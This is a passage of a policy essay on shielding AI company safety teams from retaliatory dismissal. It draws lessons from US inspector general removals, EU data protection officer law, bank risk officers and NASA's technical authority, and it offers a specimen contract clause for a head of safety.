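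### Slaughter and Cook

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court issued the ruling that Reyes had been waiting for. By six votes to three, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, its 1935 decision upholding removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the laws on consumer protection and competition. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC member. By statute, the president could remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump removed her in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, which is not one of those grounds. Lower courts relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to order her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court ruled against her.

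The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single person, the president. Other officials use that power on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to remove them at will to keep control of it. In 1935, the Supreme Court had avoided this conclusion by classing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The 2026 majority thought that classification untenable for a body that writes binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies in the name of the United States. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

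Inspectors general lost no protection directly from the decision in Slaughter's case, because the president could already dismiss them at will. But the decision makes it much riskier to protect them with a law that allows removal only for listed reasons. The House of Representatives voted for such a law in 2020. Garvey thought in 2021 that it would probably be constitutional for most inspectors general, under an exception for lesser officials with limited duties and no authority over policy. The Court did not rule on that exception, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision may have called it into question.

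Lower courts have not treated the decision as ending all job protection in government. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled on the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a prosecutor, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026). The Justice Department had dismissed her by an email that cited Article II, although civil service law allows removal only for cause, after notice and a chance to reply. Judge Furman held such dismissals unlawful (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December, another ruling allowed an immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

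On the same day as the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook keep working as a governor of the Federal Reserve while she sued over Trump's attempt to remove her. In August 2025 Trump had written to her that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, and declared her removed. A lower court had allowed her to stay during the lawsuit, and the Supreme Court left that order in place. Caputo had taken the central bank's for-cause protection as his main model.

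According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the majority reasoned that "cause" at the Federal Reserve requires that someone be unfit for the post, so a president's wish for a more congenial governor does not qualify. The president also had to give Cook some account of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so before removing her, and he had not done this. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's argument would "transform the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection into at-will employment", as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

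This was a narrow win, since the Court did not decide whether the accusation was true and left the president free to try again after a proper procedure. Its exception for the Federal Reserve rests on a tradition of independent central banking that dates to the 1790s, which other agencies lack. Justice Clarence Thomas objected, correctly, that the statute doesn't mention notice or a hearing. The majority inferred both requirements from the phrase "for cause".

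Even so, Cook stayed at work throughout, while the eight inspectors general lost their offices in an evening. The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. A president needs a reason to remove a governor, and a court can review whether that reason is good enough and whether she had a chance to answer it. To remove an inspector general, the president only has to state a reason. Cook can also argue in court that an unlawful dismissal would deprive her of the rest of a 14-year term, whereas the inspectors general can claim only 30 more days in office.

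### Why companies are not bound

The constitutional argument against removal protections does not apply to a private company. Article II concerns the executive power of the United States, which an agency uses when it enforces a mandate of Congress against private parties. A safety team at an AI company enforces no such mandate, and the chief executive has no constitutional power over its members that a contract could infringe. A chief executive's authority comes from the board, the company's charter and state law, and the company may limit it, so it can restrict its chief executive's power to remove people more firmly than Congress can now restrict a president's.

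The decision could still affect AI researchers indirectly. If Congress set up an independent federal commission to license powerful models or hear complaints from dismissed researchers, the president could probably remove its members at will. Researchers therefore could not count on the commission to be independent of the administration in power.

Reyes's reasoning about remedies carries over much better, because it relied on the ordinary test for an injunction rather than on the Constitution. American courts are also reluctant to make an employer take someone back when they can award money instead. A researcher whose contract promised only 30 days' notice would probably win about a month's pay, a negligible sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

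### What happened to the work

When the inspectors general were dismissed, their staff remained, including more than 1,600 people at Health and Human Services, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026, revised August) has the fullest figures on what happened to these offices. It found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff at the end of May 2026 than in December 2024. The Partnership has criticized the president's cuts to the federal workforce, but it worked from official data.

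The Partnership also counted the reports listed in the summaries that inspectors general must produce every six months. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the average office issued 15% fewer audit reports than it had averaged from 2020 to 2024. Investigative reports, which deal with people suspected of fraud or other misconduct, fell by 25%. They fell most at the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff. The Treasury's office lost 31% of its staff and issued 55% fewer investigative reports, Education lost 28% and issued 54% fewer, and Housing and Urban Development lost 25% and issued 59% fewer. The Partnership says a shrinking office drops investigations first because most of them are optional.

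These comparisons have several weaknesses. They count reports without regard to size, as the Partnership acknowledges, so a review of one building counts as much as an audit of a national programme. A government shutdown took up 43 days of the half-year, nearly a quarter of it. The Partnership allows for the shutdown when it discusses late publication, but apparently not when it compares the number of reports. The earlier years include the pandemic, when emergency spending gave auditors an unusual amount to review. Homeland Security had not released its summary for the period by mid-August, so the comparison probably omits a large department. These problems are unlikely to explain falls of more than half, but they could explain much of an average fall of 15%.

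It is also unclear how much of the decline the dismissals caused. The watchdog for the tax service, a separate office within the Treasury, shrank from 800 employees to about 680 in less than a year, although Trump had left its acting head in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Watchdog Office Loses 15% of Workers Amid Wider Job Cuts* (2025). Its staff left through ordinary turnover and a government-wide programme that paid people to resign. In Bloomberg Government's *DOGE ‘Starved’ Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026), Democrats on the House Oversight Committee blame the same programme, together with layoffs, for the losses at several other offices. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that most federal agencies lost more than 10% of their staff in 2025 and several lost more than 30%. Even a perfect rule against removing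 inspectors general would not have prevented these staff losses at their offices.

*Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a panel at a government accounting conference in July 2026. An acting inspector general said there that there had never been a better time to do the job, because fraud was getting so much attention. In one week of June, the House passed 11 bills against fraud in federal programmes.

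The Partnership's figures are some evidence against this view, since fraud cases belong to the category of work that fell most. But the two accounts may partly describe different work. An agency's leaders usually want to hear that a contractor has been cheating them, but they are less keen to hear that their own decisions have done damage. An inspector general's office can do well at the first kind of inquiry while neglecting the second. Safety researchers at AI companies also make both kinds of finding. When Anthropic's researchers discovered spammers using Claude, the company tightened its monitoring. A company has much less reason to welcome the discovery that customers give higher ratings to conversations that may harm them.

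An inspector general who keeps the post can still have trouble doing the work. Trump did not dismiss Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of Homeland Security, but in March 2026 Cuffari complained in a letter to Congress that the department's "intransigence is impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications". *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes the letter.

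### Weak points in the rule

The Inspector General Act sets no penalty for a president who ignores the notice requirement, and in practice a dismissal takes effect as soon as the agency disables the inspector general's email account. If the eight inspectors general win their case, the government may owe them back pay, perhaps only for the month of notice that the president skipped, and taxpayers would fund it.

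The Senate could have penalized the removals itself by refusing to confirm any new inspector general until Trump explained why he had removed the old ones. In January 2025 the law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in Lawfare that the inspectors' independence depended less on legal protections than on whether Congress stood up for them, and he doubted that it would. By late September the Senate had confirmed two of Trump's nominees. One of them, Cheryl Mason, became inspector general of Veterans Affairs after serving as a senior adviser to the department's secretary.

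Acting inspectors general, who lacked Senate confirmation, were even easier to replace. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a policy institute, counted 28 offices without a Senate-confirmed head. By April 2026 Trump had replaced acting inspectors general at five agencies, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). One of them was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials there were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Nobody has shown that this complaint led to the replacement. The law required the next acting head to come from an inspector general's office, but the president could choose which official.

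AI companies should expect the same problem. If a contract protects the head of a safety team but not a temporary replacement, management can leave the post vacant and appoint acting heads for as long as it likes. OpenAI had an interim head of safety systems in July 2026, though for ordinary reasons.

The courts were also slow. Reyes gave her first full ruling eight months after the emails, and the question of back pay was still open ten months after that. A late ruling can still be of some use to an inspector general, whose audit may run for a year or more, but a safety assessor may have only weeks. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned launch because of what its assessors had found. If the company had instead dismissed those assessors and they had sued at once, a court moving at the same speed would have given its first full ruling about half a year after the model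 went on sale.

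## Setting terms of office and dismissal rules

An assessor who is dismissed a few weeks before a launch cannot get a court ruling in time. Their contract therefore has to specify how long the post lasts and what the company must do before ending it early. At-will employment gives the assessor neither a guaranteed term nor a required dismissal process.

### The length of the post

One advantage of an open-ended post is that nobody has to decide on a set date whether to keep a critic. But the company has not promised any particular period, so a researcher who loses the post has little to claim. A fixed term gives the researcher a claim to the remaining years, much as Lisa Cook could point to the rest of her 14-year term at the Federal Reserve.

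American contract law reduces what a researcher can claim if they are dismissed before their term ends. A dismissed employee normally has to look for comparable work, and a court deducts what they earn, or could have earned, from the damages. A researcher dismissed with three years left on a salary of $400,000 loses $1.2 million in future pay. But if a rival company hires them the following week at the same salary, a court would award almost nothing for that loss. The contract can avoid this by naming a sum that the company owes whatever the researcher does next.

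Renewable terms create a different pressure, because management can remove someone by letting their term expire, without making an accusation or giving reasons, and the departure looks routine. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one year at a time, so a member's renewal is never more than 12 months away. A longer renewable term helps less than it seems to, since someone who hopes to stay has reason to be careful from the first day.

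A single term removes that worry, but a head of safety who wants to move to a well-paid research post in the same company still has to stay on good terms with the people who fill it. The company also loses good people on a fixed date, and an executive who dislikes a critic can wait for the term to end. A 15-year term would be longer than Anthropic has existed, so four or five years seems more reasonable for an AI company. That is long enough to outlast an executive's anger over a delayed launch, and the holder's technical knowledge should still be current at the end of it.

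### The FBI director and the Comptroller General

Congress limited directors of the FBI to a single ten-year term in 1976, four years after the death of J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the bureau for 48 years. It wanted both to prevent another Hoover and to shield his successors from presidents, but it put no conditions on dismissal. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993, and Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in May 2017, with more than six years of Comey's term left. The FBI was then investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign.

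The dismissal was lawful. Comey's ten-year term gave him no right to stay, though it may have made his removal more conspicuous. Eight days later the Justice Department appointed a special counsel, who took over the Russia investigation, so in this case the work continued after the person in charge was dismissed.

The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the GAO, serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution after notice and a hearing. The resolution must rest on a listed ground, such as neglect of duty, inefficiency or permanent disability. The president can sign or veto the resolution but cannot start the removal or complete it alone. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

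The difference comes mostly from who can dismiss each official, and little from the Comptroller General's extra five years in office. The president can dismiss the FBI director, who investigates people close to the president, but removing the Comptroller General, who audits agencies that answer to the president, requires Congress to act. A company can do the equivalent by taking the decision to dismiss the head of safety away from the executives whose models that person assesses.

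Even this arrangement leaves a gap when the term ends. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025. The following spring, a report by the GAO's inspector general (GAO OIG, 2026) referred to an acting Comptroller General, who could not count on 15 years in the job.

### Four dismissal rules

A company can choose among four basic rules for ending an appointment early, or combine them.

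| Rule | What management can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| At will | Dismiss for an unlawful reason, such as race | Dismiss today, with no reason given |
| After notice | Dismiss before anyone else can ask why | Dismiss for any lawful reason once the period ends |
| With board consent | Dismiss without persuading the directors | Persuade them with information it controls |
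| Only for cause | Dismiss over a disagreement or new priorities | Allege misconduct, or abolish the post if the contract allows it |

The effect of a notice requirement depends on who receives the notice. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a commentary on presidential power, calls inspectors general's protections against removal "super-thin" and credits Congress with defending much of the independence they had. An AI company has no equivalent of Congress, so its notice would have to go to the board, a regulator or the public. Notice can still be useful if an assessor keeps full access during the notice period, because 30 days may be enough to finish the tests and show the directors the results.

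Board consent suits a company better than a government agency, because a company's board already appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Its weakness is that directors depend on management for most of what they know, as Caputo found at OpenAI in 2023. A director who has heard for a year that the head of safety is slow and difficult may agree to the dismissal without any pressure. For-cause removal guards against this by limiting the reasons directors may accept.

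Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) proposed reforms for inspectors general that could include fixed terms, removal only for cause, and budget safeguards. The Supreme Court's ruling a month later may prevent Congress from restricting removal in this way, but a company can still do so.

### Reassignment and company shares

None of the four rules prevents the kind of reassignment that ended several safety teams, because the reassigned person is still employed. The contract has to protect the post and its duties as well as the person's employment.

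Shares give management another way to apply pressure. AI companies typically grant shares or options that the employee earns in stages, often over four years, and unearned shares normally lapse when the employee leaves. Suppose a researcher on $400,000 a year also has a grant worth $4 million, earned in four equal yearly parts. If the company dismisses them after one year with 30 days' notice, they receive about $33,000 in salary for the notice period and lose $3 million in unearned shares, about 90 times as much.

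Management can also use shares against someone who stays. It usually decides who gets additional grants each year and, while the company is unlisted, when staff may sell. A small grant after an unwelcome safety assessment is hard to challenge because the manager can always cite performance. Fixing the whole award on the first day removes this discretion, but the researcher still has a financial interest in a high share price. Paying only in cash would remove that interest, but the company would struggle to hire people when competitors offer them shares worth millions.

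### Data protection officers in the EU

European law already protects one kind of internal critic in private companies. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires some companies, including those whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer to check that they obey the rules on personal data. Article 38(3) forbids the company to tell the officer how to do this job, or to dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The protection covers outside contractors as well as employees.

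The EU rule depends on the company's motive. An officer whose employer cites poor performance has to show that the real reason was their data protection work. Germany goes further for officers whom companies are legally required to appoint. Whatever its motive, the company needs "just cause" to remove them from the role or end their employment, and their employment stays protected for a year after they leave the role. Just cause means facts so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to wait out an ordinary notice period. The employer must also act within two weeks of learning those facts, so it cannot rely later on an offence it already knew about.

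The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), examined the German rule in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, had made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice, saying that it was restructuring and would hand both legal advice and data protection to outside firms. The lower German courts found the dismissal invalid because a restructuring is not just cause. The last German court of appeal then asked the CJEU whether a country may protect these officers more strongly than the GDPR does. The CJEU ruled that it may, provided that a company can still dismiss an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job.

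That answer preserved a rule that could matter a great deal at an AI company. Under the EU rule alone, the officer would have had to prove that the restructuring was a pretext. German law made the reason irrelevant, and it also makes a forbidden dismissal void, which the Inspector General Act does not. But some German lawyers had argued that the rule puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for years, which is a fair complaint from a small company that wants to buy the same service elsewhere for less.

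The second case shows a more serious drawback. A man who worked at the chipmaker X-FAB chaired the works council, the elected body that represents staff in a German company, and was also the company's data protection officer. In December 2017, X-FAB removed him as data protection officer at the request of the state of Thuringia's data protection regulator. The company argued that the two positions were incompatible. He sued and won in the first two courts.

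In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU again accepted the German rule but added that it may not keep an officer in post who has a conflict of interests. Simmons & Simmons' *The CJEU Judgment on DPO’s Dismissal & Conflicts of Interest* (2023) explains that a conflict can exist if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Such an officer would be checking their own decisions. In *9 AZR 383/19* (2023), the German labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, then found for the company and held that a works council chair cannot also be the data protection officer, according to DLA Piper's *Holding simultaneous roles as works council chairperson and company data protection officer* (2024). The ruling came five and a half years after a regulator had asked for the officer's removal.

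By the same test, an executive who decides how an AI company trains its models should not hold the protected post of assessing them.

These cases are some evidence that strong dismissal rules bind private employers, but poor evidence that the rules achieve their purpose of letting officers speak more freely. Neither decision depended on whether the company was punishing unwelcome advice, and an officer who kept quiet to avoid trouble would never appear in a law report. Remedies also vary within the EU. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes an officer in Brussels who said his employer had dismissed him because of his role. He asked for three months' salary for the loss of his protected status, a small sum for most large companies.

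### Heads of risk at banks

Under Article 76(5) of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the "management body in its supervisory function". This means the directors who oversee the executives or, in countries where banks have two boards, the supervisory board. The directive does not list acceptable grounds for removal, so the directors may approve it for any reason they find sufficient.

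In 2004, before the directive, the chief executive of the British bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk. Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008. If the chief executive had needed the board's approval, the directors would have had to hear both sides before Moore left. He might still have lost his job, because accountants the bank hired to examine his claims rejected them.

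It is hard to tell from outside whether the EU rule has prevented any dismissals. If a chief executive asks the board to dismiss the head of risk and the board refuses, neither side has much reason to announce it, and a chief executive who expects a refusal may never ask. Banks also work under supervisors who vet senior staff and can demand explanations. Copying the rule on board approval would not give an AI company that outside supervision.

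### Judging a protected critic

Protection against dismissal also protects people who deserve to be dismissed. One example was Laura Wertheimer, inspector general of the agency that regulates America's housing finance companies. Joanna Derman of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Federal News Network that an official inquiry found Wertheimer had abused her authority and retaliated against her staff. The inquiry recommended her removal, but it ran from 2017 to 2021, and her staff had to work under her throughout.

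Someone outside management has to judge such accusations. If management judges them, the protection is weak. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, the company they had criticised also decided whether they had committed one. If nobody judges the accusations, a head of safety could bully staff or leak secrets without consequences.

For inspectors general, this is the job of the Integrity Committee, part of their professional council. Most of its members are inspectors general, and the FBI and the government's ethics office each have one representative. The committee can investigate and recommend, but the president or the agency's head decides what to do about its findings. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), an audit released in June, examined how the committee worked from October 2020 to March 2025.

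The committee received 16,245 complaints in that time. Its staff forwarded 460 for review, and it completed 15 investigations. The small number alone doesn't show that the committee failed, since it handles only accusations against senior officials and many complaints were irrelevant. The screening is more worrying, because one employee decided which complaints were frivolous. The committee's standards required a lawyer to check those decisions, but its chair had dropped the check in 2021 without recording the change. The GAO warned that the committee might have missed complaints with merit.

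By law, the committee should finish an investigation within 150 days or explain the delay to Congress. The GAO examined five investigations closely and found that they took between 427 and 1,246 days. Those five can't represent all 15 investigations, but the reason the committee gave for the delays probably applies to most of them. The committee has no investigators of its own and must borrow them from inspectors general's offices, which have their own work and seldom treat a colleague's alleged misconduct as urgent. The borrowed investigators failed to send 37 of the 90 required monthly progress reports.

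Delay also made the judgements worse. In one case the investigators concluded that an official had not been candid with them, but the committee attributed the official's answers to the four years between the events and the investigation. In four of the five cases the committee's conclusions differed from the investigators' in some way, often without a full explanation. The council accepted all eight GAO recommendations.

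Even a prompt, careful process would have left the final decision on dismissal to politicians. In 2024, a panel of inspectors general found that Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of Homeland Security, had abused his authority and undermined his office's independence, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Both Joe Biden and Donald Trump kept him. Yet two weeks after the mass dismissals of January 2025, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US foreign aid agency, whose office had just reported that the administration's actions were hampering aid deliveries, according to the center's *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

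Critics soon used the audit to argue against the council itself. On 1 July the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the council's chair, Cheryl Mason, demanding immediate action. Later that month House Republicans introduced a bill to abolish the council, and its supporters cited the audit (Newhouse, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, 2026). Nonprofits objected in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). In September the committee advanced the bill, which would give the White House authority to oversee inspectors general, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

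The bill responds to a real failure, but it gives the people under inspection control over discipline. Fifteen former inspectors general and acting inspectors general opposed it in a letter published by POGO (2026). They accepted that the system needed improving but wanted Congress to strengthen the council instead. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) describes proposals that a panel of the council's former leaders made in September. Mark Greenblatt wanted to write the council's vetting of nominees into law, while Allison Lerner addressed the council's funding, most of which comes from the inspectors general's own offices.

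Both ideas apply to companies. Careful vetting matters more when a bad appointment is hard to undo, and whoever investigates a head of safety should not depend on that person or the executives for pay. Arranging an investigator is easier for an AI company than for the council, because a company may have only one or two protected posts and can hire someone from outside in advance instead of borrowing an investigator. A company should be able to afford this, since the Integrity Committee's whole allocation for 2025 was $1.3 million, less than some AI researchers earn in a year.

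### A specimen clause for a head of safety

The clause below is an invented example, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to local law. "Independent directors" means board members who are not executives, large shareholders or close associates of either. The clause would bind the company only towards the person who signs it. To cover later heads of safety, the company would have to put the same terms in its charter.

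> 1. The independent directors appoint the Head of Safety for a single term of five years.

The chief executive can suggest candidates but cannot choose one. Because the term is single, nobody can use renewal as a reward.

> 2. Nobody may instruct the Head of Safety on how to assess a model or what to conclude.

This line adapts Article 38(3) of the GDPR. Management can still choose the launch date and, if the company's rules allow it, release a model despite an unfavorable assessment.

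> 3. The company may end the appointment early only for serious misconduct, persistent neglect of duty, inability to do the work, or a conflict of interest that the Head of Safety refuses to end. Neither an unwelcome finding nor a reorganisation is a ground for removal.

The last ground follows *X-FAB*, and the exclusion of reorganisations follows *Leistritz*. The list leaves out "breach of trust" because the phrase can cover almost any quarrel. Selling secrets to a competitor would still count as serious misconduct.

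> 4. The company must put any accusation in writing within 30 days of learning the facts. An outside investigator, whom the independent directors chose at the start of the term, hears the Head of Safety's reply and reports to the directors within 60 days.

The first deadline is a looser version of the German two-week rule. Choosing the investigator before any dispute keeps either side from looking for a sympathetic one and avoids the search for volunteers that slowed the Integrity Committee.

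> 5. The Head of Safety keeps the post, pay and access until two-thirds of the independent directors have read the investigator's report and voted to end the appointment. The investigator may suspend access to a system if there is evidence of a serious security risk.

An assessor can therefore finish testing a model while the accusation is pending. The exception is necessary because a thief with access to a model could copy it in much less than 60 days. The investigator, not the chief executive, decides whether the exception applies.

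> 6. Moving the Head of Safety to another job, cutting their pay, or giving their main duties to someone else without their written agreement counts as ending the appointment.

Without this line, the company could comply with the first five and still do what OpenAI and Meta did with their safety teams. The line protects only the team's head, so management could still move everyone else.

> 7. The company fixes the salary and share awards for the whole term at the start. If it ends the appointment in breach of this clause, it owes the remaining salary and shares at once, regardless of what the Head of Safety earns elsewhere.

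The final words deal with the deduction for a new job. The amount has to stay close to what the person would have received, because American courts refuse to enforce sums they regard as a penalty. A large AI company could easily afford it, so the payment mainly protects the researcher. The written accusation and the directors' vote are more likely to deter the company.

> 8. A deputy has the same protection while acting as Head of Safety. The independent directors must fill a vacancy within four months. For a year after the term, the company may end the former Head of Safety's employment only on the grounds and by the procedure in lines 3 to 5.

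The first two sentences stop management from relying on unprotected acting heads. The third copies the German protection for former data protection officers. It makes it harder for the company to punish its head of safety after the term ends for an assessment made in the final months.

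## Choosing whom the team reports to

Even if a contract protects the head of safety's job for five years, the board may not learn what the team finds. If the team's assessments go only to an executive who wants to launch the model, that executive can soften the summary that reaches the board. In most companies, one boss receives a team's findings, sets its work and judges its performance, but a company can divide these powers.

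### Two bosses for one auditor

The chief audit executive, who runs the internal audit unit, usually reports "functionally" to the board and "administratively" to a member of management. Through the functional line, the board approves the unit's work plan and budget, authorises the hiring and removal of its head, and hears its findings. The administrative line covers everyday matters such as expenses and personnel procedures.

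The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), issued by the profession's international body, The Institute of Internal Auditors, set out this arrangement and took effect in January 2025. They recommend that the auditor report administratively to the chief executive, because an auditor who answers to someone junior lacks the standing to challenge senior managers. The board should also meet the auditor without management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter.

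The standards are weaker on pay. The board only has to give senior management its views on the auditor's performance and salary, so a chief executive who cannot unilaterally dismiss an auditor may still be able to award a poor bonus. If a company's structure makes independence impossible, the auditor need only document the problem and any safeguards.

In its standards, the Institute of Internal Auditors warns that auditors' independence is threatened when they examine an activity run by the same executive they report to. Its example is an auditor who reports to the finance chief and audits the treasury, which the finance chief also runs. OpenAI's safety teams have been in a similar position since July 2026, when the company put safety and research under one vice president. The institute makes an exception for the chief executive, who ultimately runs everything. At a company where the chief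 executive also decides on releases, the second reporting line, to the board, is therefore essential.

### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

The best data on reporting lines come from banks. A chief risk officer estimates how much a bank could lose and tries to keep its lenders and traders within limits. Like a safety assessor, the officer delays profitable business because of harm that may never happen.

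Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They could establish the risk officer's reporting line for only 85 of the larger banks, which lost 26% of their market value on average. After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other features, they found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks whose risk officer reported to neither the board nor the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Return on equity showed the same pattern.

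These are large differences between very small groups. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one bank's collapse could shift either average a long way. The result held under several changes of method, including a longer crisis period and a control for how each bank had fared in the crisis of 1998, but those checks used much the same few banks.

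Two of the study's other results matter for designing a safety committee. Having a board risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often. In the study's main estimate, the association turned positive only at six or seven meetings a year, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some versions of the analysis did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time, and a safety team gains little from reporting to directors who want the same thing as management.

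Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which appeared in a journal the following year, had a broader measure and more years of data. They studied 72 listed bank groups that held 78% of American banking assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they scored each group's risk function on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer at all;
- whether that officer was an executive;
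- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and smaller losses on their worst trading days in 2007 and 2008. But the score measures the officer's rank and the committee's quality, not whom the officer reported to. The finding therefore supports giving a head of safety high status, but it is not direct evidence about whom that person should report to.

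### Whether careful banks choose careful structures

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, who would then look effective even if the bank would have behaved the same way without one. A bank that plans to take big risks may also hire a strong officer because it needs one, which would make strong officers look worse than they are. This might explain an oddity in the findings of Aebi and colleagues. Those six banks probably had something else in common, since it is hard to believe that a risk officer who reports to the chief executive does more harm than having no risk officer. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical tool for ruling out such hidden differences.

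Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that had suffered most in the Russian debt crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade than other banks, and did not strengthen them any faster. That points to a lasting difference in culture between banks. They then compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent trait. A stronger risk function still went with smaller extreme losses a year later.

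This method cannot control for a change in management's attitude toward risk. A new chief executive who dislikes risk may promote the risk officer and sell the dangerous assets in the same year, and the drop in risk would then appear to result from the promotion. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes could not explain the whole association, though they thought the two explanations were very difficult to separate.

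Regulators sometimes remove part of the choice. A later study, *Risk governance*, examined American bank groups after regulators had demanded higher standards. Groups whose boards set explicit limits on risk performed better and had smaller extreme losses. But banks still differed in how fully they complied, so regulation is only a partial answer, and the study concerns limits on risk more than reporting lines.

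Research on internal auditors suggests that independence helps only when the auditors are also competent. Abbott, Daugherty, Parker and Peters (2016) surveyed chief internal auditors at 189 large American companies, and measured independence by how much the board's audit committee, rather than management, oversaw them. Companies had fewer signs of manipulated profits only when their auditors were both independent and competent. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) had earlier found a similar association using a combined score for audit quality that included the reporting line. These studies have the same self-selection problem as the bank research.

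A strong risk function probably reduces risk, but the evidence for a direct reporting line to the board comes from very few banks. An AI company that voluntarily sets up such a line might have listened to its safety team anyway. The line could still be useful if the company later changes owners. Twitter's ethics team lost its protection within about a week of such a change.

### NASA after the loss of Columbia

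The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but mission managers did not pursue the request.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, treated this as a failure of organisation as much as of engineering. The shuttle programme was responsible for schedule and cost, but it also controlled the technical requirements and decided when to waive them. Its safety staff depended on it for funding. The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would control the requirements, approve every waiver and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

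NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists. After Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, the agency moved much of the authority to its field centres. It now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Projects do not fund these positions, and the people in them can take a disagreement as far as the administrator.

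The new arrangement soon had a public test. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against flying because foam might again come off the tank. Griffin heard their objections but decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither man appealed. The flight went well, though that does not prove Griffin's decision was right.

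In 2003 the engineers' concerns got no further than middle managers. Three years later, the objection reached the head of the agency unchanged, and he had to put his own name to the decision. An AI company can aim for the same result without giving its assessors a veto over launches. It can also copy the rule on waivers by requiring a launch manager who wants to skip a test or raise a risk threshold to get permission from someone with no launch date to meet.

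### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

At OpenAI, a test result goes through several people before it reaches a director. Company leaders make up the Safety Advisory Group, and top management can reject its advice. Not For Private Gain points out that the group's responsibilities appear in the Preparedness Framework but not in the narrower Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaches the narrower document, so the group's role has less legal backing than the commitments in that document.

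The board's Safety and Security Committee is better protected, though it was not independent at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May, Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own management. The Decoder reported that the company made it an independent body that September under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

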